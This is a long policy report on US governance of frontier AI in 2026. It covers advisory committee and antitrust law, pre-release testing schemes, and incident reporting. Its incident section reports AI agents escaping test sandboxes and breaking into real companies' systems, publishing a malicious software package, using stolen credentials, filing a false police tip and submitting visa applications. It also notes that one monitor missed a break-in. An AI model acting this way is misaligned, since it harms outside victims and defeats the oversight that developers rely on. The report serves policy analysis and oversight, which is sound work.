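The Federal Advisory Committee Act has had more effect on groups whose outside members can vote. Congress created the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence in 2018, and its 15 members included executives from Microsoft, Amazon and Oracle, with Google's former chief executive Eric Schmidt as chair. The commission met in private, and the Electronic Privacy Information Center, a civil liberties group, sued. In 2020 a federal judge held that the act applied, so the commission had to open its meetings and release records.

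EPIC had raised a similar question about a White House committee of officials on AI, which was set up in 2018 and more closely resembled the present task force. The committee's charter allowed it to take advice from private groups but did not mention the public. EPIC (2018) asked the General Services Administration, which oversees advisory committees, for records showing whether the committee would follow the open-meeting rules.

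### How the act applies to the task force

No court appears to have considered whether the act covers the Super Intelligence Force, so any answer has to be inferred from the statute and the *Cheney* ruling. The task force itself is very probably exempt, because its members are officials and neither published account of the charter gives Rice or Sacks a vote. This is close to the arrangement the court accepted in 2005, which also involved influential outsiders.

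The working group on the accord is harder to classify, because the reports name only the two officials who run it. If it consists of officials who sometimes meet companies, it is probably exempt too. If the six signatories have permanent seats and the group sends joint recommendations to Trump, a court could well decide that it is an advisory committee.

The meeting of December 3 seems mostly exempt. The companies agreed on dates for their own audits and controls, which is a promise about their conduct and not advice to the government. They could have refused those dates, and under *Cheney* a veto can make an outsider a member of a group, but only if the group gives advice. The meeting came closer to advice when, according to CNA, the task force and the companies "reiterated the government's assessment" that recent discoveries by AI companies posed no immediate and widespread threat to cryptography,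 the mathematics that keeps data secret. A single shared statement would probably not make the meeting a committee. The argument for treating the group as one would be much stronger if the same six companies regularly helped officials reach such assessments.

Clayton, as Director of National Intelligence, may have another way to avoid the act. It does not apply to an advisory committee of his office if he decides that, for reasons of national security, the committee cannot comply. He could perhaps use this exemption if he ran the working group through his office, although there is no sign that he has done so.

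Without the exemption, the act would have let anyone read the task force's charter before the first meeting. Instead, the public learned of it through anonymous sources. Most of what outsiders know about the October and December meetings comes from White House summaries. People may be able to get documents from agencies such as the FTC through freedom of information requests, but they generally cannot request a president's own records until five years after he leaves office.

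The science advisers' council, by contrast, is an ordinary advisory committee, and earlier councils filed charters and held public meetings under the act. So the task force can deliberate in private, while the council that writes its report on AI risk should do much of its work in public.

The council might also face a legal challenge over the balance of its membership. In 2020 a federal judge found that a presidential commission on policing had broken the act because all its members came from law enforcement. Critics could make a similar argument about a council of technology investors that evaluates AI risk. This too is inference. The argument is weaker here because the council advises on all of science and technology, and because judges have often hesitated to decide what counts as fair balance.

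### Antitrust law

The signatories are competitors who have promised to meet regularly to set best practices. The Sherman Act of 1890 prohibits agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. A company that violates it can be fined up to $100 million, and customers or rivals who sue can recover three times their losses.

Most safety cooperation carries little antitrust risk. If two developers tell each other about a trick that defeats their models' safeguards, they still compete on price and quality, and their customers benefit. An agreement that each company will hire an auditor by a certain date is probably low-risk too. An agreement not to release new models for six months is much riskier, because it limits what customers can buy. Courts treat agreements between competitors to restrict output much as they treat price-fixing.

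Under US antitrust law, a good motive is not a sufficient defence for competitors who agree to limit competition. In the 1970s the National Society of Professional Engineers barred its members from competing on price, arguing that low bids led to careless work and unsafe buildings. The Supreme Court rejected that argument in 1978, holding that the Sherman Act does not allow competitors to decide that competition itself is too dangerous. Frontier developers who jointly slowed their work for safety would have to explain why their case was different.

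Standards can also harm companies that had no part in writing them. In 1980 makers of steel electrical conduit recruited 230 people to join the association that wrote a widely used American safety code and vote against allowing plastic conduit in it. Plastic conduit lost by four votes. In 1988 the Supreme Court held that one of the steel companies could be liable under antitrust law. If the accord's signatories wrote a standard that only very large companies could meet, and big customers then insisted on it, smaller developers might bring a similar claim.

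Government involvement gives companies only limited protection from antitrust suits. In a 1940 case about oil prices, the Supreme Court said officials' knowledge or tacit approval of a scheme gave the companies no immunity. Ferguson's place on the task force may make an FTC case over the accord less likely, but state attorneys general and private plaintiffs can sue without his agreement.

Companies have several legal protections when they cooperate. They may jointly ask the government for a law or policy, even one that would hurt their rivals. Under a 1993 statute, companies that notify the Justice Department and the FTC of a joint research venture are liable only for actual damages, not triple damages. A 2015 law protects companies that exchange information about cyber threats, though Congress made it temporary and let it lapse for about six weeks in 2025. Companies can also describe a plan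 to the Justice Department in advance and ask whether it would object, but the reply does not bind other plaintiffs.

The broadest protection comes from the Defense Production Act, the statute behind the 2023 reporting duty. Section 708 lets the president approve voluntary agreements among companies for national defence, and gives those companies a defence against antitrust suits over what they do under the agreements. The attorney general must first consult the chair of the FTC and find that no arrangement less harmful to competition would serve the purpose. The section also exempts work under these agreements from the Federal Advisory Committee Act, and unlike most of the Defense Production Act it has no expiry date. The Federal Emergency Management Agency used it in 2020 to let suppliers coordinate the distribution of medical equipment during the Covid-19 pandemic.

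A section 708 agreement could therefore give the signatories a secure legal basis for closer cooperation, possibly even for coordinated delays, if officials could connect these to national defence. The administration does not appear to have approved one for the accord, and without one the companies' lawyers will probably keep joint commitments modest.

### Who is absent

Civil society groups had seats on the Homeland Security board and in the consortium, but have none on the task force. In his announcement, reprinted by RedState (2026), Trump promised only to engage with such groups and with operators of critical infrastructure. The White House account of the October meeting added civil liberties advocates and law enforcement to the list and left out religious organisations.

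Neither list names smaller developers, although "other SI companies" in the October version could include them. Reflection AI, which officials had briefed on the draft order in May, is not a signatory and so took no part in the December 3 meeting. Microsoft and Amazon attended the September ceremony but did not sign. No European company signed or was invited to. The signatories are therefore working out the accord's details without some of the largest sellers of AI services.

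Developers of open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, have a particular reason to want a say, because many safety practices assume that the developer still controls a model after release. Once a developer has published the weights, it cannot block a user or withdraw the model, as OpenAI can on its own service, and it may never learn that somebody has removed the safeguards. Meta and Nvidia have both released open-weight models, so the signatories include companies that know this problem. But both are very large companies with other businesses, and a standard they find tolerable might be too expensive for a start-up or a university laboratory.

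In the Council on Foreign Relations' *Five Ways to Make the New AI Task Force a Success* (2026), Vinh Nguyen, formerly the NSA's chief AI officer, argues that self-regulation can work, but that safety and public trust will require collaboration with the major stakeholders, including the government. The task force can consult whomever it likes, but the accounts of its charter and first meeting give no timetable for consultation. No group outside the government has a stated right to see a draft or get a response to its comments.

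## Testing models before release

Officials get closest to the companies' products through pre-release testing, in which outsiders examine a model before the public can use it. American developers can use two testing schemes. The June 2026 order set up one, which the NSA leads and which covers only cyber abilities. CAISI runs an older one under agreements with individual companies, and its tests can cover other dangers.

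### One model's path through section 3

Section 3 of the order, as printed in the Federal Register, is short. To see how it works, suppose a developer is training a model that turns out to be unusually good at finding software vulnerabilities.

Officials first run the model through a benchmark, a fixed set of tasks with a scoring method, to compare it with other models. The order told the agencies to keep this benchmark classified. Public benchmarks for cyber ability often give a model a program with a known flaw and check whether the model can find the flaw and use it to break in. The classified benchmark may well work the same way, but nobody without access to it can confirm this. The agencies also set the threshold at which a model counts as a covered frontier model.

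The director of the NSA then decides whether the model meets the threshold, after consulting the national cyber director, the president's science and technology adviser, the director of CISA and Pentagon officials. The developer can ask for a decision while the model is still in development. Agencies share their assessments with developers only "as appropriate", so a developer might learn that its model is covered without learning how close the decision was.

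If the model is covered, the developer may, but does not have to, give the government access for up to 30 days before it plans to release the model to "other trusted partners". The word "other" suggests that the government is the first trusted partner.

Under the order, the government's 30-day period comes before release to the partners, but many press accounts describe it as ending with public release. Defense One's *Trump signs business-friendlier version of AI executive order* (2026), for example, describes "pre-public access", and NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Astra* describes reviews before a public launch. If the government gets the model on March 1 and uses the whole period, the public could have it on March 31 according to these accounts. Under the order, only the partners would get it that day, and the public would wait until the partners had spent some time with it. The order does not set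 the length of that second wait or specify what should happen if a developer wants to skip the partners and release the model to everyone at once.

The developer and the government choose the partners together. The aim is to give defenders a head start, as in Anthropic's limited release of Mythos. Section 2 of the order mentions rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities among the organisations that agencies should help to obtain covered models. But early access also gives partners a commercial advantage, because they can use a better model than their competitors have. The law firm Ropes & Gray (2026) warned that choosing partners this way could create a tiered system in which some companies get the most capable models first.

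Section 3 ends with a disclaimer that it does not authorise "a mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new AI models. The administration gave up little by including this, because the order does not invoke any statute that would have allowed such a requirement, as an analysis in Just Security points out.

### Why 90 days became 30

Defense One reports that the White House dropped the May draft after industry complained of overregulation. Sacks, who had reportedly lobbied against the draft along with Musk and Zuckerberg, accepted the order once the review period was cut from 90 days to 30. The White House has not explained why it chose 30 days, but a 90-day period had clear commercial drawbacks. OpenAI previewed its GPT-5.6 model in late June 2026, and by early September the government had reviewed a more powerful one, Astra. A 90-day review of GPT-5.6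 that began in late June would still have been under way when Astra was ready. A developer would also have had to hold back a finished product for three months while foreign rivals outside the scheme kept releasing theirs.

According to Defense One, the final version, unlike the draft, also specifies that the Commerce Department will take part through the director of NIST. This gives NIST, which houses CAISI, a formal role in a process that the NSA dominates.

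### The unpublished framework

The order left most of the practical details to the framework that agencies finished in early August. Constantin (2026) reported in *The White House says its AI framework is done* that the White House would not disclose the framework's contents, who had seen it or when companies would start using it. The next day Axios reported that the public would not get to read it at all, according to Homeland Security News Wire's *The White House’s Secret AI Testing Framework Threatens Trust and Innovation*.

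In September a coalition of groups from the left and the right asked the White House to publish the framework. Officials had previewed it for the industry but largely left out open-source developers, according to *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026). The White House had not released the text by October 13, when *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) listed what outsiders did not know about it, including which models it covers. No copy appears to have leaked, although the press had obtained the draft order in May.

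Anonymous sources familiar with the matter told Politico that the reviews would apply only to top-tier products from US developers and would exempt cheaper AI software, according to Semafor's *The White House maintains a little obscurity for AI security*. If so, a foreign model as capable as Mythos could reach the public without review under the scheme.

OpenAI seems to be the only developer that has publicly said it used the finished framework. Altman confirmed in early September that the administration had reviewed Astra, which OpenAI had rated as having critical cyber capability. He told Axios that the review was voluntary, "but we of course did it", and called the process productive. He did not say what the reviewers had tested or found. Neither side has to publish results or disclose that a review took place, as CBS News points out, so other companies may have used the framework without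 announcing it.

An episode in June, before the framework existed, better illustrates how the process can work. The administration asked OpenAI to stagger the release of GPT-5.6 so that officials could approve access customer by customer, according to Stan's *The US government asks OpenAI to slow its next model's release* (2026). On June 26 OpenAI opened the model to a small group of partners and told the government who they were. Altman said the company had planned to launch it openly that day. Hours later Anthropic announced that the administration had approved a limited release of its strongest cybersecurity model, according to AsiaOne's *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers* (2026).

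On July 8, Axios reported that the administration had given OpenAI "the green light" for a broad launch, as quoted in the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026). The partner stage had lasted 12 days, and the government had influenced when it began and ended. Section 3 lets officials help choose the partners but gives them no say over when the public gets a model.

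### CAISI's agreements

CAISI's scheme predates the order. In August 2024, OpenAI and Anthropic signed agreements with the centre's predecessor, the AI Safety Institute, which was to receive major new models before and after public release. CAISI has since renegotiated these agreements to reflect the Commerce secretary's directives and the administration's AI Action Plan, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI signed on May 5, 2026.

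Digital Policy Alert's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation signed frontier AI national security testing* (2026) explains that developers may give testers versions of a model with reduced or removed safeguards. When a model refuses to write an attack program, the tester learns that its safeguards work but not whether it could have written the program. That ability matters because anyone who stole the weights could train the refusals away. Hindustan Times reports that Microsoft also agreed to develop shared datasets and testing workflows with the government's scientists, who will look for unexpected behaviour in its systems.

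In December 2024, the American institute and its British counterpart published one of the few detailed public accounts of such a test, covering OpenAI's o1 model. For the cyber part, the American testers used 40 public exercises of a kind common in security competitions, in which the contestant must break into a small system and retrieve hidden text. o1 solved 18 of them (45%), while the best of the comparison models solved 14 (35%). o1 also solved three cryptography exercises that none of the other models solved.

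Newer models score far higher than these, but the test design is still useful. By giving several models the same tasks, testers can tell officials whether a new one would add much to what attackers can already get. Officials cannot judge from the score alone how much damage the model could do to a company with its own defenders, because the exercises are small and nobody is fighting back.

More recently, Scale AI, which supplies data and tests for AI models, worked with the centre to develop a chemistry benchmark called DualChem. The administration has renamed the centre the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). DualChem has 600 questions on subjects such as molecular design and synthesis, according to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership*. Experts chose questions with both harmless and harmful uses because existing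 tests mostly contained openly malicious requests. Scale then tested about 30 frontier models on the benchmark.

The models generally answered about half the questions correctly, and the best reached roughly 67%. A novice could get real help from such a model but would have trouble telling the right answers from the wrong ones. The researchers were more surprised that the models usually answered even when they recognised that a question could have a harmful use, and that they were no more likely to refuse when the risk was high and the benefit low. The government can use DualChem in future pre-release tests, although it was not itself a pre-release test of a particular model.

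Developers are the first to receive findings from tests under the agreements, and they can act on them quickly. OpenAI said in 2025 that CAISI had found two security flaws in ChatGPT Agent, which operates a computer for its user, and that OpenAI had fixed them within one business day. The public learns much less, because the original agreements did not provide for public transparency about the tests, according to the Congressional Research Service. Publication is largely voluntary.

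CAISI has published results more freely for companies that have no agreement with it. In September 2025 it reported that the most secure model it tested from the Chinese developer DeepSeek complied with 94% of openly malicious requests when testers used a common trick to bypass its safeguards, compared with 8% for the American models. Anyone could already download the DeepSeek model, so this was not pre-release testing either.

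Since then the centre has stopped publishing its research, and in August 2026 Congress began asking why, according to the Associated Press's *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026). The centre has $10 million a year and no permanent director. One director lost the job within days of being hired in April, and the next resigned after a few months. Two former officials told the Associated Press that the White House had recently asked the centre's staff to report informally to one of its own offices. Critics worry that officials could soften findings that embarrass the industry, while others hope the connection will bring the centre more influence and money.

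### The British institute

Britain's AI Security Institute, part of the government's science and technology department, also depends on voluntary access. It cannot order a developer to hand over a model or postpone a release. Even so, *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security* (2026), by Levi, Ridgway and colleagues at the law firm Skadden, describes the British government's role in testing as more institutionalised than the one in the American framework.

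The difference is partly due to funding. CAISI's budget is about one-eighth of the British institute's, which implies that the British institute has roughly $80 million a year. It tests for biological and chemical dangers as well as cyber ones, and studies whether models can act on their own and how robust their safeguards are.

The institute also publishes more of what it learns. In a December 2025 report on trends, it said that its testers had found ways around the safeguards of every system they examined, but the effort required was rising. The testers needed about ten minutes to get around one model's safeguards against requests about biological weapons, and more than seven hours for a model released six months later. A developer can use such a result to check whether its safeguards are improving, and outsiders can follow the trend without learning how to repeat the attack.

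British testers need access to American models because most of the leading developers are American. Microsoft has an agreement with the British institute, and Altman has said that work with testing bodies in both countries will become more important. Conner lists as an open question whether the August framework prevents companies from sharing models with foreign governments. If it does, the institute could lose its early access to the models that the NSA considers most dangerous.

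### What the tests can miss

The NSA's benchmark would not identify a model that is mediocre at cyberattacks but very helpful to someone making a biological weapon, one of the four dangers named in the 2023 order. A high score on a cyber benchmark also would not reveal whether a model stays within its authorised scope. In September, OpenAI scrapped the release of a newer Astra model because it "didn't quite meet the bar" for doing so (Parks, 2026, *OpenAI scraps release of new 'Astra' model over safety concerns*).

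The narrow focus is reasonable in principle, because Mythos made the danger of cyberattacks urgent, the NSA has the people to assess it, and CAISI can examine other dangers under its own agreements. But CAISI has only $10 million a year to cover everything the NSA leaves out.

Ropes & Gray point out that because the threshold is secret, developers may not know in advance whether a model qualifies, and nobody can comment on the criteria as they could on a proposed regulation. Foreign developers have another reason not to take part, because they would be handing their models to an American intelligence agency. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that the NSA's director both sets the standard and decides which models meet it, with no outside expert to catch mistakes. Under its proposal, federally funded research centres such as MIT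 Lincoln Laboratory would assess the evaluations, and NIST would publish criteria for choosing trusted partners. These centres already do secret work and take no money from developers.

Semafor's columnist replies that critics expect too much of the reviews. He argues that nobody can yet certify a model as safe, and that the reviews are really meant to give the government advance knowledge of what is coming. In his view, this knowledge is worth keeping private because it may be useful for both attack and defence. There is also a technical case for some secrecy, because models learn from published tests. A high score on a familiar test may show only that the model has seen the questions, so Scale kept the DualChem data private.

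These arguments justify hiding the questions and the results, but they are weaker grounds for hiding the rules. Homeland Security News Wire suggests that the White House could safely publish its definition of a covered model and its evaluation criteria, while restricting anything that would help an attacker. Driving tests work similarly, in that candidates know what the examiner will assess but not the route. The secrecy also hurts the government, because the public cannot tell whether reviewers approved a model after a thorough examination or as a favour to a friendly company.

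Thirty days may also be too short, as the Congressional Research Service warns. Some failures are rare enough that testers need a great many attempts to see them. If a model does something dangerous in a fraction p of its tasks, the chance of seeing this at least once in n independent tasks is

chance = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

Testers need to run about 30,000 tasks to have a 95% chance of seeing a failure that occurs once in 10,000 tasks. If each task takes an hour and they run 40 copies of the model at a time, the work takes 750 hours, or just over 31 days. They can finish sooner by running more copies, so money and computing power may limit them more than time does.

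Reviewing test results is slow work for a small staff. Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist who studies how to evaluate AI agents, told the Associated Press that older methods check only the final answer, such as whether an agent booked the right flight. But the agent may have made a serious mistake along the way, which testers can find only by examining every step.

The James Madison Institute, a free-market think tank, is more optimistic about short reviews. It endorses Ball and Frazier's proposal that developers give CAISI access to models with substantially new abilities a few weeks before release, which would give officials time to identify threats and coordinate a response. A few weeks is probably enough to discover that a model can break into common software, as Mythos could, but is less likely to be enough to find rare failures or dangers that appear only when someone connects the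 model to new tools. Developers can reduce this problem by involving the government during development, as section 3 allows, and CAISI can keep testing after release.

If the testers find something alarming, they cannot order the developer to delay the release. The GPT-5.6 episode suggests that a request may be enough, at least for a company that had just seen the Commerce Department force Anthropic to withdraw two models. Some critics therefore think the government already has too much power over releases. The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) calls the arrangement a de facto licensing regime, and the Center for American Progress, which usually disagrees with conservatives about regulation, reaches the same conclusion.

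The two complaints are compatible because officials have no legal power to delay a dangerous model, yet they can pressure a company without publishing a reason or facing a judge. The Center for American Progress wants Congress to grant a temporary power to restrict models, subject to disclosure and court review. The James Madison Institute fears that any checkpoint where officials can stop a release will eventually become a political tool, whatever its designers intended.

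Anthropic has drafted a bill that tries to meet both concerns. Business Today's *Anthropic quietly pitches draft bill* describes a copy that Politico obtained. To suspend a model, the Commerce Department would have to ask a federal judge. The model would have to pose a foreseeable and imminent danger of more than $1 billion in damage, or of death or severe injury to more than 50 people, through a cyberattack, a biological weapon or its escape from the developer's control. This high threshold suits Anthropic, which has already lost access to its own market once. In late November, Tam's *Emerging Frontier AI Safety Requirements* noted that Congress had not yet passed any of the bills that would require evaluation before release.

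All these schemes are tied to a model's release, but a developer's own staff can use the model long before then. The 30-day period never begins for a model that stays inside the company. OpenAI's decision to scrap a release, for instance, kept that model from customers but did not by itself stop employees from running it. Internal versions may also be riskier than public ones, because researchers often work with reduced safeguards and give the model access to valuable systems. Versions prepared for outside testers may be riskier for the same reasons, so careless testing can itself cause an accident.

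On October 16 CAISSI, the NSA and CISA published ten voluntary practices for this stage, summarised in The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices*. The agencies advise companies to give an AI agent only the access it needs for its task, and to block all network connections not on an approved list. They also recommend planting canaries, which are decoys that alert staff if an agent touches something outside its permitted area, and testing controls and monitors by trying to defeat them.

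This guidance deals with the danger more directly than a review shortly before release can. It also avoids the objection that government testing of internal models would require giving officials near-constant access to a company's most valuable secrets. But the company still decides how much risk to accept. The agencies recommend that it bring in independent auditors and start or resume training only when its own senior leadership is satisfied.

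## Reporting incidents and sharing information

AI agents are models that carry out long tasks on their own with tools such as a web browser. In several tests in 2026, agents reached computers outside the test and broke into some of them. The developers often did not notice for weeks or months, and some of the victims did not notice at all. Officials cannot see into a developer's test systems, so they usually learn of such an accident only if the developer or a victim tells them.

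### What officials need to hear, and why companies hesitate

When an agent breaks into a system, officials most urgently need to know whose system it is, what the agent took and whether the intrusion has stopped. The owner can then change stolen passwords and look for damage. Officials also need to know how the agent did it. In July, OpenAI's models escaped from an isolated test environment through a previously unknown software vulnerability, and anyone else running the same software would have been vulnerable too.

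Other developers can use the information too. On July 21 OpenAI announced that its models had attacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and data. This prompted Anthropic to search its own test records. It began on July 23 and found three break-ins by its own models the next day, according to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). Neither Anthropic nor the two victims it had managed to reach had noticed them. The discovery of these accidents is good evidence that sharing works. It worked partly because the announcement was public. If OpenAI had told only the government, Anthropic could not have acted until officials passed the warning on.

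Companies still have legal reasons to hesitate. Section 4 of the June 2026 order, in the Federal Register, directs the attorney general to prioritise cases against people who use AI, including AI agents, to break into computers. The main federal anti-hacking law mostly punishes intentional access, so a developer whose test went wrong by accident probably has a good defence. But legal experts have warned that anti-hacking and product-liability laws weren't written with AI models in mind, according to The News International's *Scott Kupor reveals how the ‘Super Intelligence’ task force will push AI*. Kupor, one of the task force's vice chairs, also said it would work closely with the Justice Department, the FTC and possibly the Securities and Exchange Commission, so these agencies may well learn of any accident a company reports.

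Bad publicity also deters companies from reporting incidents, especially since a rival that doesn't report its own may look safer than it is. In the filing for its planned public share sale, Anthropic warned investors that government bodies might single it out for investigations or enforcement, as reported in Hindustan Times' *Anthropic warns Trump administration could target company employees' visas*. The filing connects this risk to the company's views on AI policy, not to its incident reports, but a company that expects hostile treatment has a reason to be careful about what information it gives the government.

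Developers also worry about trade secrets. The Congressional Research Service says companies in the voluntary testing scheme may face more probing questions about model design, training data and the results of their red-teaming. An incident report could lead to the same questions, because investigators often need these details to explain why a model malfunctioned.

### The delays in 2026

OpenAI's technical report of August 2026 dates the Hugging Face attack to July 11–13. The company was testing several models on a benchmark of cyber abilities and had reduced their usual refusals for the test. Hugging Face detected the intruder, contained it and announced the attack on July 16. OpenAI traced the attack to its own models on July 20, four days after that announcement, and said so publicly the next day, in a statement quoted in Common Dreams' *Calls for Guardrails Grow as OpenAI Discloses 'Unprecedented'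 Autonomous Cyber Attack*.

In its three cases, Anthropic had told the models that they were in a simulation without internet access. A misunderstanding with Irregular, the firm that supplied the test environments, had left the connection open. Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that shared its name with the fictional target, and got into a database containing several hundred rows. Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package in PyPI, the public library of Python software, and 15 real systems ran it within about an hour. One belonged to a security company, and the model used credentials stolen from that company to get further into its systems. An internal research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application, but stopped after it concluded that the target was real.

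Anthropic notified the victims on July 27 and published its account on July 30. The account does not mention notifying any federal agency. In August, while collecting records for an outside investigation by METR, the company discovered that its search had missed some tests with internet access. In one of these tests, from January, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 carried out a fourth break-in. Anthropic published this case on September 9 in an assessment that The Next Web summarised in *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models*.

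The company then looked for less serious cases. It found that a model had sent an invented tip about an unsolved murder to a Philadelphia police website, where a spam filter caught it before investigators saw it. A model had also submitted 20 incomplete visa applications through the State Department's public website, and the department did not process them, according to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic Reveals Claude AI Model Went Rogue, Submitted Fake Tip To Police*.

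| Event | Date | Developer found out | Victim or government learned | Public learned | Event to discovery | Discovery to notice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI models attack Hugging Face | July 11–13 | July 20 | Hugging Face detected it by July 16 | July 16 (attack); July 21 (OpenAI's role) | 7–9 days | 1 day, to the public |
| Three Anthropic break-ins | April onwards | July 24 | Notices to victims July 27 | July 30 | 12–16 weeks for the earliest | 3 days |
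| Fourth Anthropic break-in | January | August | By September 9 | September 9 | 6–8 months | At most 39 days |
| False police tip | July 18 | September 28 | October 7 | October 9 | 72 days | 9 days |
| One visa application | May | Late September | State Department October 8; task force October 9 | October 9 | 4–5 months | 8–17 days |
| 19 visa applications | August 2025 or August 2026 | Late September | As above | October 9 | 13–14 months or 3–9 weeks | 8–17 days |

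All dates are in 2026 unless the table gives another year. Where a source names only a month, the range covers every possible day, and "late September" means the last ten days of the month. Sources disagree about when the 19 visa applications were filed. PJ Media's *AI Filed 20 Visa Applications. Trump’s White House Wants Answers* (2026) dates them to August 2025, but HuffPost's Greek report, *AI agent της Anthropic υπέβαλε 20 αιτήσεις για βίζα στις ΗΠΑ*, dates them to August 2026. Because these dates are almost a year apart, the case is not reliable evidence of how slow Anthropic was.

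Most of the delay came before the developers knew anything had happened. In the Philadelphia case, discovery took 72 of the 81 days between the false tip and the call to the police. Developers run so many tests that staff could not read all the records. For its second search, Anthropic scanned about 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access, which left 9.2 million, or about 2%, for a Claude model to review. Automated review can also miss incidents. One of the company's newer monitors, which reads a model's written reasoning, would have missed the Mythos 5 break-in because the model's reasoning led the monitor to conclude that the environment was a simulation.

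The delays after discovery were shorter but harder to excuse, since it should not take nine days to tell a police department about one false tip. The Philadelphia police called the delay "unacceptable", according to The Business Times' *Anthropic reports new AI misbehaviour on government sites and fake police tip*.

The table includes only accidents at OpenAI and Anthropic. It cannot show whether other developers had fewer, because a company that has never searched its records for accidents would have none to report, even if some had occurred.

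### The task force's reporting system

The visa applications led to the task force's first public demand on the industry. On October 9, the day Anthropic contacted the task force, its leaders issued a statement saying that companies must disclose incidents immediately, cooperate with federal and state law enforcement, repair any damage and prevent a repetition. They wrote that this process "is not optional" and that they would not tolerate delayed notification. *Anthropic breaches spark White House AI reporting mandate* (Curi, Caputo and Fried, 2026) printed the statement in full.

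The statement cites the accord, which is unenforceable, and the government's general responsibility to protect its systems, but no statute that requires these reports. It sets no penalty, does not define an incident and does not specify how many hours or days "immediately" allows. A company that ignored it would break the law only if some other rule already required it to report. Curi and colleagues therefore go too far, legally, when they describe the statement as the end of an approach that had been voluntary, at least in name.

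Full public transparency may also conflict with what victims want. Anthropic's October report left out the names of the organisations involved because some had asked it to. One reason to have a confidential channel is that a report to the government can include names that the public version omits.

The task force's statement accused Anthropic's models of "fraudulent use" of government systems, although the company had found the cases itself and disclosed them. Anthropic said that, in the case of the police tip, the model appeared to have been producing example content for its task and not trying to mislead anyone. Another developer with a similar undisclosed incident might conclude from this that silence is safer, or that it should report sooner than Anthropic did, particularly if a victim is likely to trace the activity back to it.

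According to Stan, the task force assigned the permanent reporting system to Emil Michael of the Pentagon on October 15, and the system should give the government early warning of breaches, hacks, jailbreaks and other problems. A jailbreak is a way of getting a model to ignore its safeguards, and users find new ones all the time. Most are minor, so Michael will need a threshold for seriousness, or officials could miss a break-in among hundreds of trivial reports. He will also have to decide who can read the reports and whether enforcement agencies may use them.

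Michael's position is another difficulty, because Anthropic sued the Pentagon in March and may not want to send it confidential accounts of its own failures. An office with no contracts or lawsuits involving the developers would be easier to trust. But the Pentagon has experts who can understand a technical report and act on it quickly.

The task force does not intend to rely on company reports alone. In an October 12 interview, described in MeriTalk's *White House AI Task Force Weighs Safety, US Competitiveness*, Kupor said officials would not "sit around and wait" for companies to say they had done their work. He suggested that outside auditors could report to company boards while the government kept the ability to check compliance. The December 3 deadlines do not include one for the reporting system.

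### The clearinghouse for software flaws

Michael's system is for things that go wrong with AI models, whereas the clearinghouse in section 2(d) of the June order is for flaws in ordinary software, which AI models can now find very quickly. An official quoted in Associated Press' *Anthropic’s Mythos model found vulnerabilities in classified US government systems, official says* (2026) said that Mythos identified vulnerabilities in highly secure government systems within hours during a test with US intelligence agencies. Senator Warner had said that the model "broke into" almost all of the classified systems, but the official said that finding the flaws within hours did not mean that the model could exploit them in that time.

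The Treasury must consult the national cyber director, the NSA and CISA when it forms the clearinghouse, but the order does not name a director or specify which office will do the daily work. The choice of Treasury makes some sense because banks have exchanged warnings about cyber threats through an industry centre since 1999.

To illustrate the tasks the order gives the clearinghouse, suppose a developer wants to use its model to search for flaws in a file-transfer program that thousands of small banks and hospitals use.

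The clearinghouse would first check whether anyone else was already scanning the program. This would avoid duplicate work and keep a bank's security staff from mistaking a friendly scan for an attack. If the model reported a flaw, engineers would try to reproduce it, since some automated findings are wrong and others describe mistakes that no attacker could use. The clearinghouse would then rank the flaw against others awaiting repair, presumably by how easily an attacker could use it and how many important systems it affected. The program's maker normally writes the patch, a small update that removes the flaw. Finally, the clearinghouse would help get the patch to the banks and hospitals.

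Installing the patch is urgent because attackers can compare the old and new versions of a program to work out what was repaired. A hospital that has not installed the patch may therefore be in more danger after its release than before. The clearinghouse cannot make private organisations install patches. CISA can issue binding directives to civilian federal agencies, and the order tells it to do so, but these directives do not apply to private organisations such as community banks.

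The clearinghouse's progress is hard to establish. The order set a deadline of July 2. A week later, the Congressional Research Service still discussed the clearinghouse as a plan that could help if officials carried it out with timely and usable information. Treasury had not specifically requested money for it in the fiscal year 2027 budget. Existing staff can arrange meetings and mailing lists, but reproducing and ranking large numbers of flaws takes engineers and computing power.

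The clearinghouse could also create a new danger. The Congressional Research Service warns that a central store of sensitive model details and threat data would attract attackers. A list of confirmed but unfixed flaws would be especially valuable to them. The Mythos test suggests that even classified government systems may not be secure enough to hold such a list.

### The 2015 information-sharing law

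The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 lets companies share "cyber threat indicators" with each other and the government. The term covers security vulnerabilities, ways of exploiting them and the harm an attack has caused. Before sharing, a company must remove personal information that it knows is not directly related to the threat.

In return, the act protects the company from lawsuits for sharing information as the act prescribes, and it lets competitors exchange the information without violating antitrust law. The government must not release the information in response to freedom of information requests. The company keeps its legal rights over any trade secrets it shares, and regulators cannot use the information to take action against its lawful activities.

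These protections suit the clearinghouse better than they suit Michael's system. The act protects the sharing of information but not the conduct it describes, so a victim could still sue over the break-in itself. An agent that fills in a public visa form has not necessarily attacked anything, so a report about it may not count as a threat indicator. It is also unclear whether a jailbreak counts when it affects only what a model will write.

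To be immune from lawsuits, a company that shares indicators electronically with the federal government must also generally use the system run by the Department of Homeland Security, of which CISA is part. The president can designate another civilian agency to receive them, but not the Pentagon or the NSA. Treasury could meet this requirement by taking in reports through CISA. If Michael ran his system from the Pentagon, companies might have no immunity for what they sent directly to it.

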